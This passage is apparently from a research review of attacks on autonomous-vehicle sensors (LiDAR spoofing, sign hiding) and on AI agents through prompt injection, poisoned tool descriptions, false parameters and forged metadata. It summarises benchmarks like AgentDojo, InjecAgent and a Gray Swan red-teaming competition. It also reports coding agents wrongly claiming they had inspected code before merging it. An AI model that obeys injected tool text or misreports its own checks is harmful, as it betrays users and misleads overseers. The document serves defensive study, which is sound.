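Memory can't fully explain why the commercial cars did so well. C1 had no memory and still resisted every attack, while C2, the only car that failed, had it. The formula also treats the moments as independent, but a marking that works at one distance may well work at the next, which makes hiding the sign easier than the formula predicts. The two attacks that always worked on C2 must have kept the sign hidden throughout the approach.

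The low test speed probably also helped the cars. The number of moments is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. At normal speeds it has fewer chances to recognise the sign, so attacks that hide a sign might work more often than they did on the parking roof. Wang and colleagues did not try to create false signs on the commercial cars, although their formula suggests that this would be the easier attack.

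### LiDAR attacks at road speed

Until recently, physical tests of LiDAR spoofing used stationary sensors or vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended them to 60 km/h in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025). A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road, towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. Attackers at the roadside, up to 110 metres from the car, tried to remove the pedestrian from the LiDAR's readings. The researchers made four drives at each of six speeds and measured how often the object detector missed the pedestrian.

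They also recorded how often it missed the pedestrian with no attack, and that rate makes a big difference to the results. The table compares miss rates with and without the attack for a newer LiDAR without pulse checks and for one that checks whether returning pulses are its own. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | No pulse checks: missed without attack | No pulse checks: missed under attack | With pulse checks: missed without attack | With pulse checks: missed under attack |
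|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

For the LiDAR without pulse checks, the attack made the detector miss a pedestrian at distances down to 20 metres. At 60 km/h, a car needs about that distance to brake, not counting the driver's reaction time. The car's speed made little difference to the attack.

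For the LiDAR with pulse checks, the attack was highly effective beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it had no visible effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack. A 50% attack success rate in that range is therefore not evidence that the attack worked. The two columns also come from different detectors, so they don't show how much protection the pulse checks gave.

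These are all detector errors, since a person was driving. In separate tests, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware. At 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable model car that it had stopped for without the attack. At 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These demonstrations have no reported success rate, but they show that a false signal can pass through every stage of the system and affect how the vehicle drives.

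Sato and colleagues conclude that a high-speed crash is very likely feasible. The argument is reasonable, but it combines results from two experiments that differed in more than speed. The Autoware vehicle used a different LiDAR, with a predictable scanning pattern, and a simpler detector that groups nearby points into objects. Commercial robotaxis may also have their own protections. The attack that removes objects leaves a distinctive noise pattern in the readings, so a vehicle could in principle detect it and slow down.

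### Current detectors under simulated attack

Most of these physical tests used older detectors. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested nine newer ones by altering LiDAR data recorded on real drives. Their benchmark contains more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 driving sequences of about 20 seconds each. In half of the tests, they inserted the points of a vehicle recorded elsewhere and accounted for the real objects it would block from view. In the other half, they deleted most or all of the points in the direction of a real vehicle.

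Each trial involved one false vehicle, or one real vehicle targeted for removal, in a single frame. An insertion succeeded if the detector drew a box that closely matched the false vehicle's box, meaning that the volume the two boxes shared was at least 70% of the total volume they covered. A removal succeeded if no box matched the real vehicle that closely. Insertions succeeded in 7% to 54% of trials and removals in 50% to 100%, depending on the detector and the setting.

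| Detector | Frames used | Score on unaltered data | False vehicle accepted (strongest setting) | Real vehicle missed (mildest setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The score is mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100. Detectors with better scores missed fewer real vehicles under attack but accepted more false ones. A developer who looked only at the score would not notice the false vehicles, because each is one error among many correct detections. MSF-8f accepted more than half of the false vehicles in the data, but its score fell by only 0.3 points.

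*ATLAS* attributes the weakness to a common training technique. To give detectors more examples, developers copy vehicles from one recording and paste them into another, sometimes in places where a real LiDAR could not have seen them. A detector trained this way may learn to treat pasted vehicles as normal. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supporting it is indirect. Zhang, Panse and colleagues gave one detector an extra memory of what had recently been in the scene. It then missed fewer real vehicles, but it accepted somewhat more false ones in five of the six settings. A direct test would compare the same detector trained with and without pasted vehicles.

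These detectors used many frames but relied mostly on the newest one, so they did not resist brief attacks as the cars that stored traffic signs did. One detector that combined four frames missed the target in about 47% of trials as soon as a single altered frame arrived, and in about 90% when all four were altered. When the next unaltered frame arrived, the rate fell to about 15%, although three of the four frames were still altered. A detector that uses earlier frames may therefore react to a new error almost at once and recover just as quickly.

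The removal rates probably overstate the danger. The benchmark counted only frames in which the simulated attack took effect, and it based the share of deleted points on a close-range indoor test by Sato and colleagues. The strict matching rule also counts a slightly misplaced box as a missed vehicle, although that box could still make the car brake. It likewise counts a false vehicle with a badly fitting box as a failed attack, even if a real car would have stopped for it. Zhang, Panse and colleagues note that they have not yet checked the results with physical attacks.

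### From detector errors to driving errors

Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed used recorded data or simulated driving, and only some included physical tests. Cost, safety rules and access to equipment limit physical testing. With recorded data, researchers can run hundreds of thousands of trials and compare detectors under identical conditions, which they cannot do on a road. But a simulated attack usually reaches the sensors as its designer intended, while on a road the light changes, the aim drifts and the attacker may not know which sensors the car has.

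Road tests include these difficulties, but for safety, researchers drive slowly or keep the pedestrian out of the lane, and they can do only a few runs. Tests of commercial cars show that these restrictions can make an attack look weaker than it would be in traffic. Simulations are therefore more useful for comparing detectors, and physical tests for finding out whether an attack is possible. Neither measures how likely an attack is to succeed on an ordinary street.

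A detector's error may not cause a driving error, because an object missing from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera. Most self-driving cars combine several sensors, but only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined had been tested on such a system. Combining sensors doesn't guarantee safety, however, as one of the nine detectors in *ATLAS* also used camera images and still accepted up to 37% of the false vehicles.

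Researchers also disagree about how long an error has to last to affect the car's driving. Sato and colleagues argue that a false obstacle can be dangerous even if it appears for only a few frames, because the car may brake hard at once. Zhang, Luo and colleagues expect that it usually has to last longer to affect the car's plan. The answer for a given car depends on its tracker and planner, which a test of the detector alone leaves out.

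The immediate result of a successful attack on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested was a missing symbol on a display. A driver watching the road would still have seen the stop sign. The same error matters more in a driverless vehicle that acts on its sign reader, though such vehicles are also the most likely to have other sensors and maps to check the reading against.

### Text in a scene and on a screen

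Some robots use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and can read words in a picture. If the delivery cart had such a model, a cardboard sign reading "all couriers leave parcels here" could make it fail even if the model read the sign correctly, because the cart might treat the words as an instruction from somebody entitled to give one. More accurate perception does not prevent this, and a model that reads small or distant text more reliably gives an attacker more places to put such text.

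The safeguards in an ordinary driving system don't address the problem either. Tracking filters out brief errors, but a sign stays where it is. LiDAR can confirm that a board is beside the road, but not whether the person who wrote on it had any authority. The survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues excludes vehicles controlled by large general-purpose models, so its findings on where errors stop propagating may not apply to those vehicles. A robot that sends single images to a model and acts on each answer may have no tracking stage.

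A robot also cannot ignore all written instructions, because it has to obey stop signs and diversion notices. As with the delivery notes in the order database, it should follow an instruction only if the writer had the authority to give it. The database can at least record which customer typed a note, but a photograph of a sign does not show who wrote it.

Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and then clicking and typing, face a similar problem. One screenshot may show an operating system warning, the browser's own buttons, an advertisement and a stranger's comment. These come from separate programs and sources, but the model receives them as one image. The agent's developer can label the whole screenshot as untrusted, but that label also covers the genuine buttons and warnings the agent needs to do its work.

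An attacker who controls part of a web page can therefore try to deceive the agent in two ways. The page can display a command, which is indirect prompt injection through an image, as Greshake and colleagues foresaw in 2023. It can also display false information about the screen itself, such as a picture of a system message saying that the user has already approved a payment. Like other forged data, this message can get past a defence that looks for commands. Software that reads the page's code could identify the message as part of the website, but an agent that relies on the screenshot alone can judge it only by its appearance, which the attacker chose.

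## Crafted results returned by tools

Most tools return text in named fields, unlike a screenshot, which merges the work of several authors into one image. The software behind the tool can often identify who supplied each field, but the language model receives only the text. The model may treat a sentence in one field as an instruction, accept a false value in another, or attribute either to the wrong author.

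### One tool call, step by step

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for listing tools, calling them and returning results. The program that offers the tools is a server, and the agent's own software connects to it as a client. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, defines the messages they exchange. Suppose the courier company's agent has to deliver order 4172:

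1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the values the tool needs. The client adds all of this to the model's context.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool that looks up orders and one argument, the order number.
3. The client sends the call to the server, which finds the order and returns a result. This can contain text, images or structured data, plus a flag that shows whether the call failed.
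4. The client appends the result to the context.
5. The model reads the whole context again and chooses its next action, such as calling the driving tool with the address from the result.

The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs and recommends that clients validate results before the model sees them. If the server has published a schema for its outputs, the client can check that a result has the right form. This check catches a missing address or a word where a number belongs, but it misses a false address or a command in a free-text field, because both have the right form. The specification also recommends passing the error message from a failed call to the model so that the model can correct the call and retry. The model is therefore supposed to act on error messages, which are also text from outside.

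### Who could have written each field

The result for order 4172 might look like this:

| Field | Value | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | 4172 | The order database |
| Last changed by | Depot staff | The order database, from the employee's login |
| Address | 12 Mill Lane | The customer, but only an address that the company's map recognises |
| Delivery note | A request to use the side entrance | The customer, in free text |

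*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how agents handle hostile tool results, similarly lets the attacker write the text of a product or doctor review but not its star rating or the reviewer's name. A real reviewer does choose the rating, but only from a few numbers, so that field can hold a false value but not a command.

Who wrote a field also matters when its text is about permission. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that maintain computer networks. In its scenarios, anyone might have written the text of a support ticket, but only the company's change-management system could write the approval record, so a claim in a ticket that a manager had approved a change did not count as approval. Three small open models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 trials with attacks. Half of these trials used plausible claims, such as fake approvals,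 and half used blunt commands.

MCP allows optional notes on the intended audience and priority of a result's content and when it was last modified, but these don't identify who wrote it. In March 2026, a working group still had on its agenda whether to extend the protocol's labels for tools to tool responses, according to a blog post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol (2026)).

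### A result that contains an instruction

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result contains the file's identifier, which the agent could not have known beforehand and needs for its next call. The result also contains an instruction to send a copy to another address. If the agent sends that copy, the attacker has hijacked the agent.

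Both pieces of outside text influence what the agent does, so a defence that blocked every such influence would also stop the agent from sending Alice her report. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* separates them by their relation to the user's request. The identifier fills in a detail of a task that the user set, while the extra recipient extends the task beyond what the user authorised. In symbols, with O for a tool output and c for a call that the agent proposes,

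Induced(c, O) ⇏ Permitted(c)

A tool output can cause the agent to propose a call without authorising that call. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the unauthorised call has a real effect, such as sending a message or changing a record. An agent that discusses the injected request, or proposes a call that a safeguard then blocks, does not count as hijacked.

### A result that contains a false value

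Suppose the delivery cart has to collect a parcel from a pharmacy. The agent calls a map tool, which returns the pharmacy's official address and some customer reviews. In one review, a customer claims that the pharmacy has moved to Canal Street, and the agent sends the cart there. The agent's mistake was to let a review determine the destination. It called the right tools in the right order, and it may have correctly identified the review as a customer's.

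Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this parameter poisoning. They define a source's authority for a particular task T, where r is the source and f is a fact that the agent needs:

A_T(r, f) = 1 if task T entitles r to support f, and 0 otherwise

For the trip to the pharmacy, the agent should take the destination from the official address rather than the review. If the user had asked what customers think of the pharmacy, the reviews would have been the right source. Permanently labeling each source "trusted" or "untrusted" therefore can't work in every case. Ignoring reviews altogether can also leave the agent with an outdated address, since a customer may notice that a shop has moved before anybody updates the listing.

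To measure the problem, Wang, Ma and colleagues added 144 pairs of cases to AgentDojo, the suite of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. Each pair is the same user task with and without a false value in the outside content. An attack succeeds if the agent executes a tool call containing the attacker's value. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 134 of 144 trials with the open model Qwen3.6-27B and in 83 with the older GPT-4o. Without an attack, the two models completed 90% and 82% of the tasks, so they could usually find the right value.

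Some defences against injected instructions helped only a little. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data, lowered the attack's success rate to 69% on Qwen3.6-27B and left it at about 60% on GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request after the outside text left the rates at 72% and 52%. These methods are meant to stop a model from obeying instructions in outside text, but a false address contains no instructions. CaMeL, a system that tracks where values come from and restricts how the agent may use them, cut the rates to 0.7% and 2.1%, but with it the two models completed only 44% and 40% of the tasks when there was no attack.

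The attack's high success rates without such a system were measured under conditions that favour the attacker, who may know the user's task in advance. Wang, Ma and colleagues also built the benchmark alongside a defence for exactly these cases. The rates show that the weakness exists, but they don't measure how often ordinary misinformation in a review would mislead an agent.

### A result that contains false metadata

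Metadata is information about data, such as who sent it, when, or which tool returned it. Suppose a company tells its agent to change a delivery route only if the depot manager asks. The agent fetches the messages about an order, and the database returns only one, from the customer. The model misreads part of the customer's text as a separate message from the depot manager and changes the route. It applied the company's rule correctly, but the manager never sent that message.

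This is harder to guard against than the false review. In that case, a rule about which sources to trust would have sent the cart to the right pharmacy, but here the attacker has deceived the model about the source itself. Conventional software finds the boundaries between fields by exact rules, but a language model infers them from the text, so it can mistake words inside one field for another field or a whole record.

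Choi and colleagues named this agent data injection. They first tested six models on 157 cases, outside any agent. The models read a tool response and answered questions such as who wrote the first comment or what number a button had. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's value. Most of the data was in JSON, a text format with named fields that mail, calendar and code-hosting services use. The rest imitated the numbered list of page elements that a browsing agent receives.

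| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The six models were about equally vulnerable on JSON but differed widely on web pages. The questions also differed between the two columns, and the web data was synthetic and followed the format of one open-source agent, so comparing the columns does not isolate the effect of format. All six models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

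#### Defences that look for commands

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as an agent in AgentDojo against 108 new attacks that used false metadata and 935 existing attacks that used injected instructions. With no added defence, the injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of trials and the false metadata in 49.1%.

Some defences designed for injected instructions had little effect. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which scans incoming text for such instructions, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 others. AlignmentCheck, which uses a second model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, missed 94 of the 108 and identified the false data as the reason in only one of the 14 it flagged. This is expected, because changing a route for the depot manager does fit the company's instructions. Making the agent plan its actions before reading any outside data lowered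 the attacks' success rate only to 40.7%, because a sound plan can still use a false name or address. Defences that restricted the agent's actions by explicit rules, or kept outside text away from the model that chooses them, roughly halved the rate, to between 22% and 25%. Only strict tracking of where each value came from stopped every attack, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

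The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% may be partly due to the false-metadata attacks being new. The instruction attacks were already public, so developers could have trained their models to resist them, and nobody had tailored those attacks to GPT-5.2. The 0.2% rate is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2 resists injected instructions in general, and training on forged metadata might lower the 49.1% rate.

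An agent's record of its own earlier steps is metadata too. Choi and colleagues tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) on a code change with a misleading description. The agents read only the description, but concluded that they had already inspected the code and found it harmless, and went on to merge the change. By default, all three ask the user to approve a merge, but the explanation they displayed was based on the same false record, so a user would have had to check the code outside the agent to notice the error. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

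### Text from a tool's publisher

Invariant Labs, a security company, introduced the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025 for hiding instructions in tool descriptions, which the model reads but the user normally doesn't. For example, a weather tool's description might tell the agent to consult the same publisher's traffic tool before every trip. The delivery agent could follow this instruction even on a day when it doesn't check the weather. A description can also work without giving orders. *SPA* notes that crafted metadata can bias an agent towards choosing a compromised tool.

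The attacker needs more access than a customer who types a delivery note, because somebody at the company has to install the attacker's server. This can happen without a break-in, since servers are distributed as packages and through public registries. Checking the description at installation may not be enough, because MCP allows a server's list of tools to change later. Servers can also attach labels to their tools, such as "read-only". The protocol's maintainers warn that a malicious server can put this label on a tool that deletes files, and the specification requires clients not to trust such labels unless they trust the server.

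Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined whether frameworks, the software packages that developers use to build agents, filter out such text before it reaches the model. They tested 18 models with 12 frameworks in 45 attack scenarios. Most scenarios placed the text in the tool's description, and the others used places such as the input schema or the tool's response. No framework had an intentional defence. The attack success rate was 22.9% overall and ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% depending on the model. A trial counted as a success if the agent at least sent the attacker's tool call. They confirmed that a secret had reached the attacker in 12.1% of the successes, or just under 3% of all trials.

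A model that resists hostile tool outputs may still follow hostile tool descriptions. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put the same text into either a tool's output or its description and ran 13 models on the same AgentDojo tasks. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's task in 8.8% of trials when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was more resistant depended on where the text was. However, testing only outputs is mainly a problem for a few models. For the median model, the output rate was within 1.4 percentage points of the higher of the two rates.

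### How AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents

Much of this evidence comes from AgentDojo or extensions of it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments with working tools and invented data. Each has a set of user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and a set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Every user task meets every injection task from the same environment:

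| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one pair, the user asks for a room in the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while a tool output contains an instruction to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. A trial is one run of the agent on one such pair. After each trial, ordinary code checks what the agent did by inspecting the simulated bookings, emails or bank transfers. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might deceive it too.

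They report three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which it carries out the injection task.

An agent that books the London room and ignores the rest scores on utility under attack. If it books the Paris hotel, the attack has succeeded, whether or not it also books London. If it stops at the first suspicious sentence and books nothing, the attack fails, but the agent gets no credit for utility. Reporting only the attack success rate would make this last agent look ideal, although it is useless to the traveller.

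A low attack success rate can also mean that the model was too weak to do what the attacker wanted. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often accepted the injected task but failed to complete it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also gives agents the injection tasks as ordinary requests, to see whether they can complete them. The paper reports over 900 pairs of user and injection tasks in the suite, up from 629. CAISI has also fixed bugs in the default scenarios and added harder injection tasks, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

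AgentDojo places the hostile text where the agent should look to complete the user's task, so its scores measure what happens once the text is there, not how likely an attacker is to get it there. The standard suite covers only instructions injected into tool outputs. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions on real MCP servers, points out that such tests were not designed for attacks that act before the agent calls a tool. A good score also gives no assurance about false values or false metadata, which is why Choi and colleagues and Wang, Ma and colleagues had to add their own cases.

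InjecAgent, from the same year, is a simpler test that starts each trial with the poisoned tool result already in front of the model. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases. For 30 of the goals, such as unlocking a door, the attack succeeds if the model's next action is the harmful call. The other 32 involve stealing data, so the model must fetch the data and then send it to the attacker. GPT-4 makes up the tool's reply to the fetch request.

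Under the basic attack, an agent running the GPT-4 of that time fetched the private data in 33% of the theft trials. It sent the data on in 98% of those trials, so almost all the failed thefts failed at the first step.

InjecAgent is cheap to run on many models, but it doesn't test whether the agent finishes the user's task, so it can't measure how much a defence interferes with that work. Its main score also leaves out trials in which the model gives an invalid reply, whereas AgentDojo counts every pair and records a failed attack if the attacker's goal isn't met. A model that often gives invalid replies can therefore look safer on AgentDojo than on InjecAgent.

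## How often tested agents are hijacked

AgentDojo and InjecAgent test every model with the same hostile texts, which developers may have trained newer models to resist. More recent tests therefore let people or programs keep writing new attacks, and success rates vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5.1, also includes results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Without defences aimed at injection, between 0.18% and 91% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, depending on the test.

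### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, held a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worked with it on the research. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the paper they published in March 2026, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

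The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as shopping, healthcare or home-automation software, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer by looking at the screen. Each scenario began partway through a task. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The contestant had to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The harmful action always resembled the agent's normal work, which makes it harder to spot than a sudden money transfer abroad. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw how it responded and could revise their text.

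#### What counted as a success

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. Software first checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user, and the attack needed more than 7 on every criterion. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second. An attack therefore usually counted as a failure if the agent did the harm but then told the user about it.

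The published rates count only attempts in which the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply also passed the second check, so they are lower than the rates of hijacking, which probably matter more to a customer harmed by the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, had a published rate of 0.5%, and its reply passed the second check in 24% of cases, so it must have carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

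The choice of denominator matters even more. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The paper divides successes by all attempts, including those never submitted, which gives 3.2% across all models. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. The paper's choice is sensible because contestants submitted the attempts that looked promising, but it makes the rate depend partly on how much they experimented.

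#### Differences between models and settings

Contestants hijacked every model at least once. The hijack rates and scenario counts below leave out four scenarios from a trial round. Contestants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Two smaller models from the same family as Opus 4.5 had hijack rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Contestants kept succeeding at a roughly steady pace against every model, so they were not running out of attacks that worked.

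General ability explained little of the difference between models. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of difficult science questions was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, although the two had similar science scores. The paper concludes that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

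The hijacking rate was 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real coding agents, which, according to the paper, may have resembled material from the models' safety training. Some models did worse at computer use than at tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was hijacked in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts, and Opus 4.5 in 1.1% and 0.6%. Three models could not process images and skipped the computer-use scenarios, so the averages cover different sets of models.

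#### Attacks transfer mostly from robust models to weaker ones

After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, against all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

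Attacks transferred from strong models to weaker ones much more often than the reverse. Of the 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker therefore learns little about beating a strong model by practising on a weak one, and attacks developed against strong models also threaten people who run weaker ones.

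The paper's explanation is that an attack that overcomes strong safety training must exploit a weakness many models share. That fits its finding that a group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Skill may also be a factor, since the contestants who beat Opus 4.5 were probably better at writing attacks in general. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

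#### How far the rates apply outside the competition

The contestants knew each scenario in detail, so the rates are an upper bound, but only for attacks of this kind. Contestants could not continue an attack over several turns, and most models ran without thinking, which means writing out their reasoning before answering. In the transfer test, 30% of attacks on Kimi K2 worked with thinking and 35% without.

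A small number of skilled contestants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the paper's narrow error margins (about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points for each setting) probably understate the uncertainty. But most models faced between 130 and 160 contestants, and the paper found no clear link between the number of contestants and the success rate. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the rates. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise recommends such comparisons to users choosing a model, and describes competitions as useful for finding attacks on models that already resist the known ones.

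### Figures for newer models

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's system card of September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. The score is the probability that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. Opus 5 scored 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, the best was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most scored between 24% and 53%.

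Fable 5.1's result is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Most of these were in computer use, where the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. The 1.0% average therefore understates the risk for someone who uses the agent to operate a computer.

The comparison with other developers is reasonably fair but imperfect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their defences against injection, while Anthropic understands that the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with such defences. This would, if anything, understate Claude's lead. Anthropic also excluded models that contestants had attacked directly, because those do worse on attacks tailored to them. But Gray Swan gives participating developers the attacks against their own models to help them improve resistance. Developers may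 therefore have trained a new model on attacks against its predecessors, in which case a benchmark of similar attacks would overstate its resistance to unfamiliar ones.

The Fable 5.1 figures describe the immediate predecessor of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show why any hijacking rate has to specify how the attack reached the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked, while attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A courier company that read only the direct-attack result would overestimate how well its delivery agent handles customers' notes.

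Developers also choose which results to put first. According to Simula, a Norwegian research institute, researchers at CAISS analysed Anthropic's earlier system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, which the card reported beneath a reassuring headline. The summary of the Fable 5.1 card likewise calls the model Anthropic's most robust on the Gray Swan benchmark. Tables later in the card show that the older Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better in coding and, without extra safeguards, in the browser.

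### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks against each model. It takes few resources, is repeatable and is useful for comparing models, but the attacks become outdated. An adaptive test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, because the tester studies how the particular model or defence behaves and revises the attack in response.

In January 2025, CAISI tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted the known attacks in AgentDojo much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded in 11% of trials. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker, to write new attacks for this model. The team developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in the simulated office and tested them on others it had set aside. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of trials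 on these unpractised tasks, so it must have exploited something more general than the details of particular tasks. The model is now old and the 81% doesn't describe current ones, but the experiment shows that a good score on known attacks guarantees little about resistance to new ones.

The averages also don't show how serious the successful attacks are. In tests of five attacker goals, CAISI found that the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program but rarely completed a longer plan to steal files, delete them and demand a ransom. A failed theft and a harmless unwanted email count equally in an average, so CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately.

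#### An automated attacker in coding

Anthropic's system card includes tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its earlier results to write better attacks. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

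A stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised Fable 5.1's rate to 56.87%. The rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 and from 0.3% to 19.47% for Sonnet 5 (all with thinking). Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the newer one, so comparing the two models with either version alone would have been misleading.

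These rates describe a very well-prepared attacker. Unlike CAISI's red team, Shade trained on the same scenarios it later attacked, so it could exploit their details. Anthropic considers the stronger version a useful stress test but does not expect real attackers to have this advantage, since they usually don't know the agent's setup and risk detection with each attempt. But Shade had practised on earlier Claude models, and an attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the rates can't serve as strict upper bounds.

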